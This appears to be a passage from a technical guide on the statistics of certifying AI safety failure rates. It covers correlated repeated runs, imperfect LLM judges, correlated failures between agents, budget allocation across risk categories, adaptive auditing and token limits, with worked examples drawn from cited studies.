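It may be simpler to use optstop to determine when to stop and a betting test, which is valid under any stopping rule, to determine the verdict. The evaluator would draw the items independently from the stated task distribution and bet only on the first run of each, because later runs of an item aren't independent of the first. A set of 200 items provides up to 200 bets, and a system with no failures passes after 73. If optstop ends testing before the capital reaches 20, the result is unresolved, and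 the evaluator can draw new items and continue from the same capital.

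## What happens when runs are not independent or are graded wrongly?

Running 200 prompts ten times each gives 2,000 results but only 200 independent draws from the task distribution, so the repeats add less information than fresh prompts would. The calculations so far also assume that the grader is always right.

### More prompts or more runs per prompt?

Suppose an evaluator draws m prompts at random and runs each one k times. The observed failure rate can miss the true rate because the prompts happen to be easy or hard, or because the system is lucky or unlucky on them. Its variance is

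B/m + W/(mk).

B, the between-prompt variance, measures how much the failure probability differs from prompt to prompt. W, the within-prompt variance, measures how much results differ between runs of the same prompt. Extra runs per prompt shrink only the W term, while extra prompts shrink both terms.

For pass-or-fail results, B + W equals p(1 − p), the variance of a single run. The correlation ρ between two runs of the same prompt is B/(B + W), so the formula becomes

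p(1 − p)/(mk) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance of mk independent runs, and the bracketed factor is the design effect, the same divisor that corrects for groups of similar prompts.

In the extreme case, some prompts always fail and the rest never do, so ρ is 1. Running 59 prompts ten times each then gives only as much information as 59 independent runs. The next table shows how many independent runs these 590 runs are equivalent to at other values of ρ.

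| Prompts × runs per prompt | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.30 | ρ = 0.77 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 590 × 1 | 590 | 590 | 590 | 590 |
| 118 × 5 | 590 | 268 | 145 | 118 |
| 59 × 10 | 590 | 159 | 74 | 59 |

The two middle correlations are the lowest and highest that *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports for GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools. The study ran most models 64 times per question. Repeated runs on one prompt, however many, give no more information than 1/ρ runs on fresh prompts, which is 3.3 runs at the lower correlation and 1.3 at the higher one.

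Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that an evaluator with a fixed number of runs should use as many prompts as possible. In their example, B is five times W and the budget is 400 runs. Running 100 prompts four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten prompts 40 times each. By the same formula, running 400 prompts once each would lower it by another 47%.

Safety failures can be even more concentrated. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) ran about 225 safety prompts three times each at temperature 0. The worst of the four models failed in 31.9% of runs, yet roughly two thirds of its prompts had no failures. That is close to the 68% expected if each prompt either always failed or always passed, and far above the 32% expected if runs were independent. The second and third runs therefore added almost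 nothing to the estimate of that model's failure rate.

### Error bars for repeated runs

A common mistake is to pool all mk results and calculate an error bar as if they were independent. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend this formula in the paper that measures the correlations. With 64 runs per question and a correlation of 0.5, the error bar is too narrow by a factor of 5.7 when the result is meant to apply to the wider population of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) warns against pooling and recommends averaging each question's runs first, then calculating the standard error from those averages.

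Miller also calculates how much repeated runs reduce the variance if the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Running each question four times halves the variance. Doubling the number of questions and running each one once also halves it, but needs only half as many runs.

The same correction applies to groups of related prompts. DROP asks several questions about each passage of text, and Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard errors for Anthropic models. On MGSM, which translates each math question into several languages, the correction made them 1.9 times as large. The correction needs enough groups, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that models express, cites a minimum of about 50.

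Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions, a model at temperature 0 always gives its likelier answer. W falls to zero but B triples, so an estimate from one run per question is no more precise than before, and repeating a question adds no information. Lowering the temperature can also change the failure rate. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions, moving to temperature 0 lowers the failure rate from 33% to 25%, so the evaluator has measured a different system from the one users will get.

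### A certificate for the list or for the population

Suppose an evaluator runs 59 prompts ten times each and sees no failures. What this result shows depends on whether the certificate covers those 59 prompts or the population the evaluator drew them from.

For the fixed list, the failure rate is the average over the 59 prompts, and the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty. If repeated runs of each prompt are independent, all 590 runs count as separate observations. For a given average failure rate, a clean record is most likely when every prompt has the same rate, so the ordinary formula is safe even if the rates differ. After a clean record, the evaluator can certify an average failure rate below 0.51% on this list.

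The same record supports a bound of only 5% for the population. If a system always fails on 1% of prompts, a sample of 59 prompts has a 55% chance of including none of them. An evaluator who treated the 590 runs as independent would then certify that the system fails less than 0.51% of the time, about half its true rate.

Evaluators usually don't know the correlation, but they can still issue a valid population certificate by counting a prompt as failed if any of its runs fails. The share of prompts that fail this way is at least p, so an upper bound on that share is also an upper bound on p. This rule makes it hard for some good systems to pass. A system that fails 1% of the time on every prompt has a 0.3% chance of completing all 590 runs without a failure, compared with 55% if the evaluator runs each prompt once.

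A betting test can use the repeats less strictly by placing one bet per prompt on the share of its runs that fail. With the usual 80% stake and ten runs per prompt, a system that fails 1% of the time on every prompt passes after about 90 prompts on average, instead of about 120 with one run each. This takes about 900 runs instead of 120, so it makes sense only if prompts are scarce or expensive to write. It saves no prompts if failures are fully concentrated in prompts that fail on every run.

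NIST's report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) shows how the choice between list and population affects published comparisons. The usual standard error, calculated from the spread of scores across questions, suits the population but is too large for the fixed list. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models differ significantly on the list but not in the population. The report also fits a model that estimates each question's difficulty, which narrows the population intervals but requires more assumptions about how difficulty varies.

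The fitted model also separates B from W. AI models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on checking logical arguments, but their results on the table problems were more consistent from run to run and varied more between questions. Repeating questions is therefore less useful for the table problems.

### Shared servers, stored answers and changing models

Runs on different prompts can also depend on each other. Mustahsan and colleagues list rate limits, slow responses and unstable external services among the sources of variation in agent tests. They counted any run longer than 120 seconds as a failure. Under such a rule, one slow hour on a shared server could cause many failures in a row. Agents that write to the same database or files can also affect later runs, unless the evaluator resets the environment before every run.

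If the test software or the provider caches an answer and returns it when the same prompt arrives again, ten recorded runs may contain only one real run. Broadwater checked that every combination of prompt and temperature in a calibration experiment had 100 unique samples. An evaluator can also turn caching off, or compare the response times and token charges of repeated runs to detect it.

A provider may also change the model during the test. The results then mix two systems, and the certificate may describe neither of them. Using a fixed model version helps where the provider allows it. In a comparison, alternating runs between the systems stops a change over time from looking like a difference between them. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* acknowledges a related weakness in its experiments, which ran one condition after another within about four hours on a single day.

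The same study measured how much failures clustered in time. Across 19 combinations of agent and condition, the largest design effect was 1.15, which would raise the 59-run plan to about 68 runs. This correction is small, but four hours of testing can't show differences between days or model versions.

Dependent runs can also invalidate betting tests, because their guarantee requires that the next run's chance of failing never drops below the unacceptable rate. If an evaluator runs each prompt ten times and bets on every run, 73 clean runs cover only eight prompts. A system that always fails on 5% of prompts then has at least a 66% chance of getting a certificate.

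### When two copies of a model fail together

Developers often estimate the reliability of a multi-agent system by multiplying the reliabilities of its agents, which is correct only if the agents fail independently. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* tested that assumption with two copies of Mistral Small 24B on 6,000 retail and financial tasks. The first agent handed its work to the second, and fixed code rather than another model graded both.

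The first copy failed 39.4% of the tasks and the second failed 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of the tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. Of the 2,418 tasks that at least one copy failed, both failed 2,177 (90.0%).

The handoff could cause part of this overlap, because a mistake by the first agent gives the second worse material. But the overlap was still about 83% for two copies that never saw each other's output. Some tasks are also harder for any model, and replacing the second copy in the handoff with a different model lowered the overlap only to 74% for a model from the same vendor and 79% for one from another vendor. In all three arrangements, failures were more strongly linked between two copies of the same model than between two different models. Using a different vendor had no consistent further effect, although the study tried only one substitute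 model of each kind.

Whether multiplication is safe depends on how the agents work together.

| System of two agents | Result if failures were independent | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Both must succeed | 38.1% success | 59.7% success |
| One success is enough | 14.6% failure | 36.3% failure |

When both agents in a chain must succeed, multiplying their success rates understates the chain's reliability, which errs on the side of caution. When one agent is a backup for the other, multiplying their failure rates makes the system look much safer than it is. Two agents that each fail on 5% of tasks would both fail on only 0.25% if their failures were independent. If their failures overlapped by 90%, both would fail on about 4.7%, so the backup would add almost no protection.

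The 90% figure comes from agents that failed more than a third of their tasks, and the overlap may differ at low failure rates. In a smaller experiment with Grok 4.5 as the first agent, the two agents failed 1.7% and 5.9% of the time, and the overlap was 29%. Both agents failed on 33 of 1,901 tasks, whereas about two would be expected if their failures were independent. The second agent failed on every task that the first failed, which the handoff may partly explain. The overlap was only 29% because the second agent also failed many tasks that the first passed.

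If two agents each fail less than 5% of the time and nothing is assumed about how their failures are related, the only guarantee is that a chain needing both fails less than 10% of the time and a pair with one as backup fails less than 5% of the time. Fitting a statistical model of the dependence may give a tighter bound, but that bound can be wrong. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* simulated three agents whose individual and pairwise success rates matched a standard model, but all three succeeded together less often than the model predicted. The fitted model's nominal 95% lower bound was correct in 36% of simulations with 250 tasks and in only 1% with 2,000, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

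The simplest remedy is to test the combined system end to end and count a run as a failure only if the whole system fails. Then 59 runs without a failure rule out a 5% failure rate, however the parts depend on each other.

### From the observed rate to the true rate

A grader can miss a failure or flag a good run. Let s be its sensitivity, the share of true failures that it flags, and let f be its false-alarm rate, the share of good runs that it flags. True failures make up a share p of all runs and good runs make up 1 − p, so the grader flags a share

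r = s × p + f × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives the true failure rate:

p = (r − f) / (s − f).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is.

Suppose a grader misses 20% of failures (a sensitivity of 80%) and never raises a false alarm. An upper bound of 5% on the observed failure rate then becomes 5%/0.8, or 6.25%, on the true rate. A system that fails 5% of the time appears to fail 4% of the time, so it passes the 59-run plan with probability 9.0% instead of 4.8%. To restore the 5% limit on false passes, the evaluator needs 74 runs with no observed failures.

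False alarms make low failure rates hard to detect. If the grader catches every failure but also flags 1% of good runs, a perfect system appears to fail 1.0% of the time, and a system that fails 0.1% of the time appears to fail 1.1%. Telling the two apart takes about 91,000 runs at the usual error rates, even if the evaluator knows the false-alarm rate exactly. If the evaluator knows only that the rate is between 0.9% and 1.1%, no number of runs is enough.

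Uncorrected false alarms only add to the failure count, so they lead an evaluator to reject more good systems but not to certify more bad ones. With this second grader, a system with a 1% failure rate appears to fail 2% of the time, and its chance of passing the 153-run plan drops from 93% to 64%.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to a grader's quality. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a grader that accepts most answers can look accurate because most answers are correct. On a system with a 1% failure rate, a grader that never flags anything is 99% accurate but useless for certification. The relevant measure is the gap between sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, s − f.

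### Calibrating a judge on human labels

Many evaluators use another language model as the judge because it is much cheaper than human reviewers. They estimate its sensitivity and false-alarm rate by comparing its labels with human labels on a smaller calibration set.

The size of the human-labeled calibration set limits how precise the result can be. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) derives a confidence interval that includes uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. In one of its examples, the judge recognizes 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Even with unlimited judge labels, it takes about 200 human labels to make the interval narrower than ten percentage points. Lee and colleagues reduce this number by starting with a small pilot, then collecting more human labels for whichever type of answer, correct or incorrect, contributes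 more uncertainty.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn this idea into a test for certification. The evaluator first works out how often the judge would flag a system at the unacceptable rate p1:

r1 = f + (s − f) × p1.

They then lower this threshold to allow for chance. With N runs labeled by the judge, and a calibration set that contains h1 failures and h0 good runs, the system passes if the judge flags a share below

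r1 − 1.645 × √[r1(1 − r1)/N + p1² × s(1 − s)/h1 + (1 − p1)² × f(1 − f)/h0].

The multiplier 1.645 corresponds to a false-pass limit of 5%. The first term under the square root accounts for random variation in the judge-labeled runs, and the other two account for uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate.

A judge with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 4.95% of runs from a system with a 5% failure rate. If the judge was calibrated on 50 failures and 950 good runs, the corrected threshold is 4.18% with 10,000 judge-labeled runs, and unlimited judge labels would raise it only to 4.26%. A system with a 1% failure rate passes easily, since the judge flags about 1.8% of its runs. But if the 1,000 human calibration labels came from that same system, the evaluator wouldn't need the judge, because 153 human labels are enough for the fixed plan.

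### When are cheap judge labels worth having?

Feng and colleagues compare their test with one that uses only the human labels. If both label sets are large and the system's true failure rate is p, the judge improves the chance of certifying a good system only if

(s − f)² > [p1² × s(1 − s)/p + (1 − p1)² × f(1 − f)/(1 − p)] / [p(1 − p)].

The judge with 80% sensitivity and 1% false alarms meets this condition when the unacceptable rate is 25% and the system fails 15% of the time, since the left side is 0.62 and the right side is 0.57. In the running example, where the unacceptable rate is 5% and the system fails 1% of the time, the right side rises to almost 5, so the same judge makes the test worse. To be useful in that example, the judge would need a sensitivity above 96% with no false alarms, or a false-alarm rate below 1.1% with perfect sensitivity.

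The condition is harder to meet at low failure rates because a calibration set from a good system contains few failures. With 1,000 human labels and a 1% failure rate, the evaluator estimates the judge's sensitivity from about ten failures. The judge's false alarms on the other 990 runs can also outnumber the failures it catches.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and harmful chatbot responses. False passes stayed near the 5% limit, and adding judge labels worked better than using human labels alone when the judge was accurate enough. Their main simulation used 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels and set the unacceptable failure rate at 25%, so the results support the method more for common failures than for rare ones.

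The paper's theorem limits false passes to 5% plus an error term, although the paper calls this a finite-sample guarantee. The error term shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, including the number of labeled failures, and could be large when there are only ten. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may be inaccurate for rare failures and suggest exact Clopper-Pearson bounds instead.

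An evaluator could apply exact bounds by allowing a 2.5% chance of error for the judge and 2.5% for the system. Suppose the judge catches 80 of 100 known failures. The exact lower bound on its sensitivity is 70.8%, so it would flag at least 3.5% of runs from a system with a 5% failure rate. The evaluator can rule out that failure rate if the judge flags none of 103 runs, compared with 74 if the sensitivity were known to be 80%. False alarms can only make the test harder to pass.

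### Reusing a judge on another system

The 100 known failures might come from earlier systems, since a good new system produces few. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the mix of correct and incorrect answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that these rates may differ between systems. On biology questions, the gap s − f for the judge Gemma 4 31B was 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B.

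A judge might share blind spots with a related model, as two copies of one model do, but this alone can't explain the difference. Mistral Large, which comes from a different company, showed the same pattern when used as a judge, with gaps of 0.09 and 0.38.

The correction divides by s − f, so a small difference between them magnifies any calibration error. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same calibration for both models led to a confident result in favor of the worse model. In some simulations, correcting with a shared calibration was less accurate than using the raw judge scores.

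The same danger applies to a certificate. Suppose an evaluator assumes the judge catches 80% of failures, as it did on an older system, and requires 74 clean runs. If the judge catches only half of the new system's failures, a system with a 5% failure rate passes 15% of the time.

Prediction-powered inference is less vulnerable to this problem. It starts with the failure rate in the human-labeled runs, then adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's average on the large set and its average on the human-labeled set. Fiedler found that the coverage of an improved version stayed close to the stated level even with weak judges. Feng and colleagues found that such methods often certified good systems more reliably than their own test. But the human-labeled runs have to come from the system under test. If that system fails 1% of the time, people would have to label about 10,000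 randomly chosen runs to find 100 failures.

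## How should a fixed budget be divided among several risks?

A release decision usually covers several risks, such as help with cyberattacks, leaks of private data and unauthorized payments. Suppose an evaluator tests ten risks and applies the limits of the running example to each. The fixed plan of 153 runs per risk takes 1,530 runs in total. That may be enough, depending on whether the evaluator wants one verdict on the model or ten separate ones.

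### One verdict on the whole model

Suppose a developer may release a model only if it passes the tests in all ten categories. A model that is unacceptable on leaks of private data has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for leaks, and the other nine tests cannot raise its chance of release. The same is true of a model that is unacceptable in any other category, so the evaluator can keep alpha at 5% in every category without correcting for the number of tests. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

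A model that is bad in one category but never fails in the other nine is certain to pass those nine tests, so its chance of release is the full 5%. Alpha should therefore not be relaxed, even though the other nine tests usually give a bad model more chances to fail.

This rule makes good models more likely to be rejected. If each test has 90% power, a model at the acceptable rate in every category passes all ten with probability 0.9^10, or 35%. The 153-run plan has slightly higher power, which raises that probability to 49%. For a 90% chance of release, each test needs about 99% power. The shortest fixed plan with that power has 234 runs and allows six failures, so the ten categories need 2,340 runs. By Wald's approximation, an SPRT with a 1% false-fail limit averages only about 118 runs per category at the acceptable rate.

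### Ten separate certificates

If the evaluator publishes a certificate for each category, the 5% limit still holds for any one certificate taken alone. But if the model fails 5% of the time in all ten categories, and the evaluator certifies each category that completes 59 clean runs, the chance of at least one false certificate is 39%. This matters most when a developer advertises the categories that passed and doesn't mention the rest.

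The Bonferroni correction divides alpha by the number of tests, so each category gets 0.5% and the chance of any false certificate stays within 5%. The number of clean runs needed per category rises from 59 to 104. The shortest plan with 90% power for each category grows from 153 runs to 279, and the longer plan allows up to five failures.

A weaker guarantee can require fewer runs. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) points to a method called e-Benjamini-Hochberg for evaluators who make many decisions. It limits the average share of certificates that are false, rather than the chance of any false one. With ten betting tests, the evaluator may certify k categories if each has a capital of at least 200/k. A category that qualifies alone needs a capital of 200, which takes 129 clean runs with the usual 80% stake. If five categories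 qualify together, each needs a capital of only 40, which takes 90 clean runs.

### Moving runs to the categories that need them

Splitting the budget equally wastes runs, because some categories give a clear result early while others are still undecided when their share runs out. Suppose the evaluator runs an SPRT in each of the ten categories, stops each test at 153 runs, and counts an unresolved test as a fail. A model with a 1% failure rate in every category then passes all ten only 17% of the time. If the tests instead share the 1,530 runs, those still undecided can use the runs left over from those that finished early. The ten tests together then need about 1,050 runs on average and rarely exhaust the budget, and the model's chance of passing all ten rises to about 54%.

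Sharing the budget across categories doesn't change the false-pass probability, because the order in which the evaluator tests the categories doesn't affect the sequence of results within any of them. If one failed category blocks release, it also helps to start with the category that looks most likely to fail.

Software that stops testing one group of tasks early does not necessarily reallocate the saved runs to other groups. According to AISI, the optstop package continues testing a group that stays uncertain only up to that group's own planned limit. An evaluator who wants to use the saved runs on other groups has to set generous limits from the start.

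### The thresholding bandit problem

*An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier, 2016) studies how to divide a budget among options to determine which are above a threshold and which are below it. In a bandit problem, each option is like a slot machine whose payouts a gambler can learn only by playing. The paper compares the more common problem of finding the best option to a contest, and the thresholding problem to an exam, which any number of candidates can pass.

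The evaluator sets a threshold τ and a margin ε. With τ at 3% and ε at 2 percentage points, the method fits the running example. Passing a category above 5% or failing one below 1% counts as a mistake, and either verdict is allowed in between. The algorithm, called APT, runs every category once and then repeatedly picks the category with the smallest index

√n × (|p̂ − τ| + ε),

where n is the number of runs so far in that category and p̂ is its observed failure rate. The index is small if a category has had few runs or if its observed rate is close to the threshold. When the budget ends, the categories with observed rates below τ pass.

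Suppose three categories have each had 50 runs, with zero, one and five failures. Their indices are 0.35, 0.21 and 0.64, so the next run goes to the category with one failure, which has the lowest index. If its observed failure rate stayed at 2%, it would keep receiving runs until it had about 139 in total. The algorithm works without being given the budget or the difficulty of the categories in advance, and each category can have its own threshold.

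The difficulty of the whole problem is

H = Σ 1 / (|p − τ| + ε)²,

summed over the K categories, where p is the true failure rate in each. After T runs, the chance of any mistake is at most

exp(−T / (64R²H) + 2 × ln((ln T + 1) × K)).

R measures how much single results can vary and is ½ for pass-or-fail data. Locatelli and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can make the error shrink faster with T/H on every problem of a given difficulty, except by constant factors.

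For ten categories at 1%, H is 6,250, and those constants keep the bound above 100% until the evaluator has done about a million runs. The theorem is a good reason to favor this way of sharing runs, but it can't support a certificate at realistic budgets.

When failures are rare, APT can also fail a category on the basis of a single run. If the first run in a category fails, its observed failure rate is 100% and its index is 0.99. A category without failures reaches that index only after 392 runs, so with a budget of 1,530 runs, an otherwise good model would never get a second run in the category that failed. The evaluator can reduce this risk by starting with a few dozen runs in every category. APT also gives many runs to categories for which either verdict is allowed. If nine categories never fail and the tenth has a failure rate of 3%, the ideal split gives the tenth about 41% of the runs.

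### Fixed budget or fixed confidence

APT has a fixed-budget guarantee. The evaluator chooses the number of runs, T, and the algorithm makes the error probability as small as it can, but how small depends on H, which is unknown. The SPRT has a fixed-confidence guarantee instead. The evaluator chooses the error probability and the test runs until it can guarantee that level, so the number of runs isn't known in advance. According to Locatelli and colleagues, results for one setting don't generally carry over to the other.

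A certificate needs a false-pass limit that is fixed in advance and holds however the budget is used. The evaluator can achieve this by using an index such as APT's to choose which category to run next, and a separate betting test in each category to reach the verdict. The guarantee holds because the index uses only past results and each bet is placed before the run. A category is unresolved if its capital hasn't reached its threshold when the budget runs out.

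### One overall rate or one for each category?

When only the overall failure rate matters, the evaluator can draw tasks from the mix expected in use and run a single test, however many categories the mix contains. In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, Hait (2026) measured how much more testing is needed to keep a separate guarantee for every category. Hait used recorded answers to MMLU, an exam benchmark with 57 subjects, to establish that Llama-3-70B-Instruct beats Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, which it does by about ten percentage points. Hait replayed the answers in random order, with both models answering the same question in each run, and used three mixes of the subjects.

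| What the result has to cover | Median paired runs |
|---|---|
| Which model is better on one chosen mix | 185–205 |
| Which model is better on all three mixes | 285 |
| An interval for the gap on each of the three mixes | 445 |
| An interval for the gap in each of the 57 subjects | 23,985–30,385 |

Covering all three mixes takes little extra testing. By the intersection-union argument, Hait doesn't have to split alpha among them, because the conclusion requires the same winner in every mix. The figures of 285 and 445 runs are somewhat optimistic, since the sampling plans behind them used knowledge of the full data.

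The last row comes from a version with two-sided intervals and less frequent checks. With those settings, a single mix takes 305 paired runs, so guarantees for all 57 subjects take 79 to 100 times as many runs. The theoretical factor is at least 57 in a simplified case with equal subjects. Hait stresses that the method in the last row is deliberately conservative, because it adds up the widths of 57 intervals. Sharper methods exist for evaluators who sample by subject but need only the overall result.

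How the runs were divided among subjects made little difference compared with this factor. The best rule used 6% to 28% fewer runs than giving each subject the same number. Neyman allocation, a classic rule from survey sampling, samples each group in proportion to its weight times the standard deviation of its results. Among equally weighted categories, one with a 10% failure rate would get three times as many runs as one with a 1% rate. This gives the most precise overall estimate for a fixed number of runs. But on the mix weighted by the number of questions per subject, it needed 32,585 paired runs to reach a verdict, while a rule that Hait designed for sequential stopping needed 23,985.

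Pooling the categories into one test takes fewer trials because it only bounds the overall failure rate. If one of ten categories makes up a tenth of use and the model never fails in the other nine, it can fail half the time in that category and still have an overall failure rate of only 5%. An evaluator who cares about each risk has to test all ten categories separately.

### Choosing questions with the help of earlier models

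An evaluator with records of earlier models can predict which questions a new model will probably get wrong and use those predictions to choose the most informative questions. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* combines such predictions with confidence sequences that remain valid even if the predictions are bad. In its simulations, no rule for choosing questions was best in every case. Random selection was always competitive and sometimes beat the adaptive rules, so the paper does not show that adaptive selection generally reduces the number of questions needed.

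The paper identifies two causes. The first is that the new model may differ from the earlier ones, which makes the predictions poor. The second is the correction for uneven selection. If the evaluator asks a question a tenth as often as under random sampling, the prediction error on that question has to count ten times as much. One surprising answer could then wipe out the capital in a betting test, so the evaluator has to keep every stake small, and evidence builds up slowly. In one simulation, an adaptive rule needed many more questions than random sampling with the same betting method, even though the rule was given the model's true chance of success on every question.

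### Which prompts should people label?

The same difficulty arises when model runs are cheap and human labels are expensive. Zhou, Xie and Liu consider a developer who has updated a model and wants to know whether its accuracy rose, fell or stayed within a tolerance. A language-model judge assesses every prompt, and the evaluator corrects the judge's average using human labels for some of the prompts, as in prediction-powered inference.

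Many methods have people label the prompts on which the judge is least certain, in line with Neyman allocation. Suppose the judge is 99% sure that only the new version answered a prompt correctly. The prompt scores +1 if the judge is right, but −1 if only the old version was correct. In an example by Zhou, Xie and Liu, Neyman allocation labels such a prompt about a sixth as often as one on which the judge is uncertain. Because the prompt is labeled so rarely, a score of −1 would count so heavily that the evaluator has to bet cautiously on every prompt, even if that score never occurs.

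The SOLD method labels each prompt at a rate at least proportional to how far the true score could fall below the judge's prediction. The table shows how many labels other methods needed, on average, for each label SOLD used.

| Data | Random prompts, no judge | Random prompts, with judge | Neyman allocation, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated updates | 2.45 | 1.16 | 6.49 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 5.41 | 1.36 | 9.47 |

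Most of the saving comes from having a good judge, because an evaluator who picks prompts at random and uses the judge needs almost as few labels as with SOLD. Neyman allocation does worse than ignoring the judge, and a more accurate judge can make it worse still. In the hardest simulated case, raising the judge's accuracy from 93.3% to 99.9% increased the labels that Neyman allocation needed from 1,426 to 2,743. On a third data set, EVOUNA, where human annotators marked the answers, the other methods needed 1.28 to 2.75 times as many labels as SOLD when they used the judge.

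These results concern changes in accuracy on a fixed pool of prompts, not a low failure rate over new tasks, but the lesson about confident judges also applies to safety tests. People have to label some of the responses that the judge calls safe with near certainty, because an undetected failure there would distort the estimate most.

### Finding failures is different from measuring their rate

A developer who wants to fix a model needs examples of serious failures, and spreading runs evenly across scenarios finds them slowly. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) tested faster search methods on 824 recorded runs of a GPT-4o airline agent in 70 scenarios. Each scenario had an impact score, from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an irreversible action, and a method earned that score for each failed run it found.

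The method is a form of Thompson sampling. For each scenario, the software keeps a probability distribution over its failure rate. Before each run, it draws one value from every distribution, multiplies each value by that scenario's impact score, and picks the scenario with the highest product. For scenarios the software hasn't tried, a statistical model makes an initial estimate of the failure rate from features such as whether the scenario involves a payment.

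| Method | Impact-weighted failures in 50 runs | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 62.2 | 24.9% |
| Simple rule (impact × observed failure rate) | 205.3 | 82.1% |
| Thompson sampling with scenario features | 215.4 | 86.1% |
| Oracle that knows every result beforehand | 250.0 | 100% |

The simple rule achieves most of the gain. The advantage over an even spread shrinks as the budget grows, and by 700 runs the even spread had found 81% of the maximum. Repeat findings of the same failure count fully toward the score, so a high total doesn't mean that the search found many different problems, a limitation that Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge.

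The search results badly distort how often the agent fails. The paper's cost figures imply that about 87% of the runs chosen by Thompson sampling failed, compared with about 43% under the even spread, because Thompson sampling favored scenarios that fail often and have a high impact score. The results can also make a scenario look safer than it is. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario with few runs is unexamined, not verified as safe.

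An evaluator who needs both a failure rate and a list of failures can split the budget. For example, a budget of 235 coding-agent runs covers the 153-run plan on randomly drawn tasks and leaves 82 runs to search for failures. The evaluator computes the failure rate only from the random tasks. The evaluator can still block release over a serious failure found in the search, and doing so adds no false passes. If the developer fixes the problem, the new version needs a new random sample.

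### What an adaptive search can certify

A search can support some conclusions, though it can't estimate an average. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) examines what an auditor may conclude after choosing each test case based on earlier results and stopping at will. It sets up two opposing hypotheses. The "model's null" is that the system meets a minimum standard in every subgroup above a certain size, such as 5% of all inputs. The "auditor's null" is that the auditor's way of searching will eventually settle on a subgroup below the standard.

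The null hypothesis is that the system meets the standard in every subgroup, so rejecting it shows that the system falls short in at least one. To test this, the auditor repeatedly picks a subgroup, draws a random case from it, and bets that the system will do worse than the standard. If the null hypothesis is true, these bets don't profit on average, whichever subgroups the auditor picks, so the usual limit on false alarms still holds.

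Suppose the standard is a failure rate of at most 5% in each category, and the auditor always bets on a failure rate of 20%. Each failure multiplies the capital by 4, and each clean run multiplies it by 0.84. Three failures in the first nine runs raise the capital from 1 to about 23, above the threshold of 20. The auditor can then conclude that at least one of the categories tried fails more than 5% of the time, even if the auditor switched categories between runs. This conclusion requires random draws within each category, so a prompt written specifically to provoke a failure doesn't count as a draw from a category that makes up 5% of use.

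Passing an audit is much harder to interpret, because rejecting the auditor's null shows only that this auditor, with this search method, failed to settle on a weak subgroup. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that a pass implies a robust system if the auditor would always find a weak subgroup that exists, but this result holds only as the budget grows without limit. They also prove that no valid test can do better than chance at declaring a pass before the auditor's preset budget runs out.

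In simulations with science questions, the less capable auditors often passed systems that had a built-in weakness. Each pass was correct as a statement about that particular audit, but a reader could easily mistake it for proof of safety. An auditor who knew exactly where the weakness lay needed only 15 to 25 cases to expose it.

The method also worked on a real system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as their housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, above the required 83%, so a test of the average alone would have approved it. But agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor learned to focus its testing on the weak categories without advance information on which were weak.

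### Many short runs or a few long ones?

An evaluator with a token budget also has to decide how many tokens each run may use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that tight limits make agents look less capable than they are. On its cybersecurity tasks, about 8% were solved only when agents could use ten million tokens or more. AISI also estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they succeed at the same rate on tasks that would take about 14 hours.

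A budget of one billion tokens covers 400 runs of 2.5 million tokens or 20 runs of 50 million. Suppose a run fails if the agent completes a dangerous task, and no run fails. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.75% for the short runs and 14% for the long ones. But the lower figure applies only to agents that stop at 2.5 million tokens, and a determined attacker has no reason to impose that limit. The full 153-run plan with the longer limit could use up to 7.65 billion tokens.

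An evaluator can't make up for short runs by repeating them. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) finds that the number of tokens an agent needs to solve a given task varies little from run to run on a logarithmic scale. If a task takes around 30 million tokens, twenty attempts of 2.5 million will probably all fail, even though they use 50 million in total. In one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model that AISI tested could finish with fewer than 30 million tokens.

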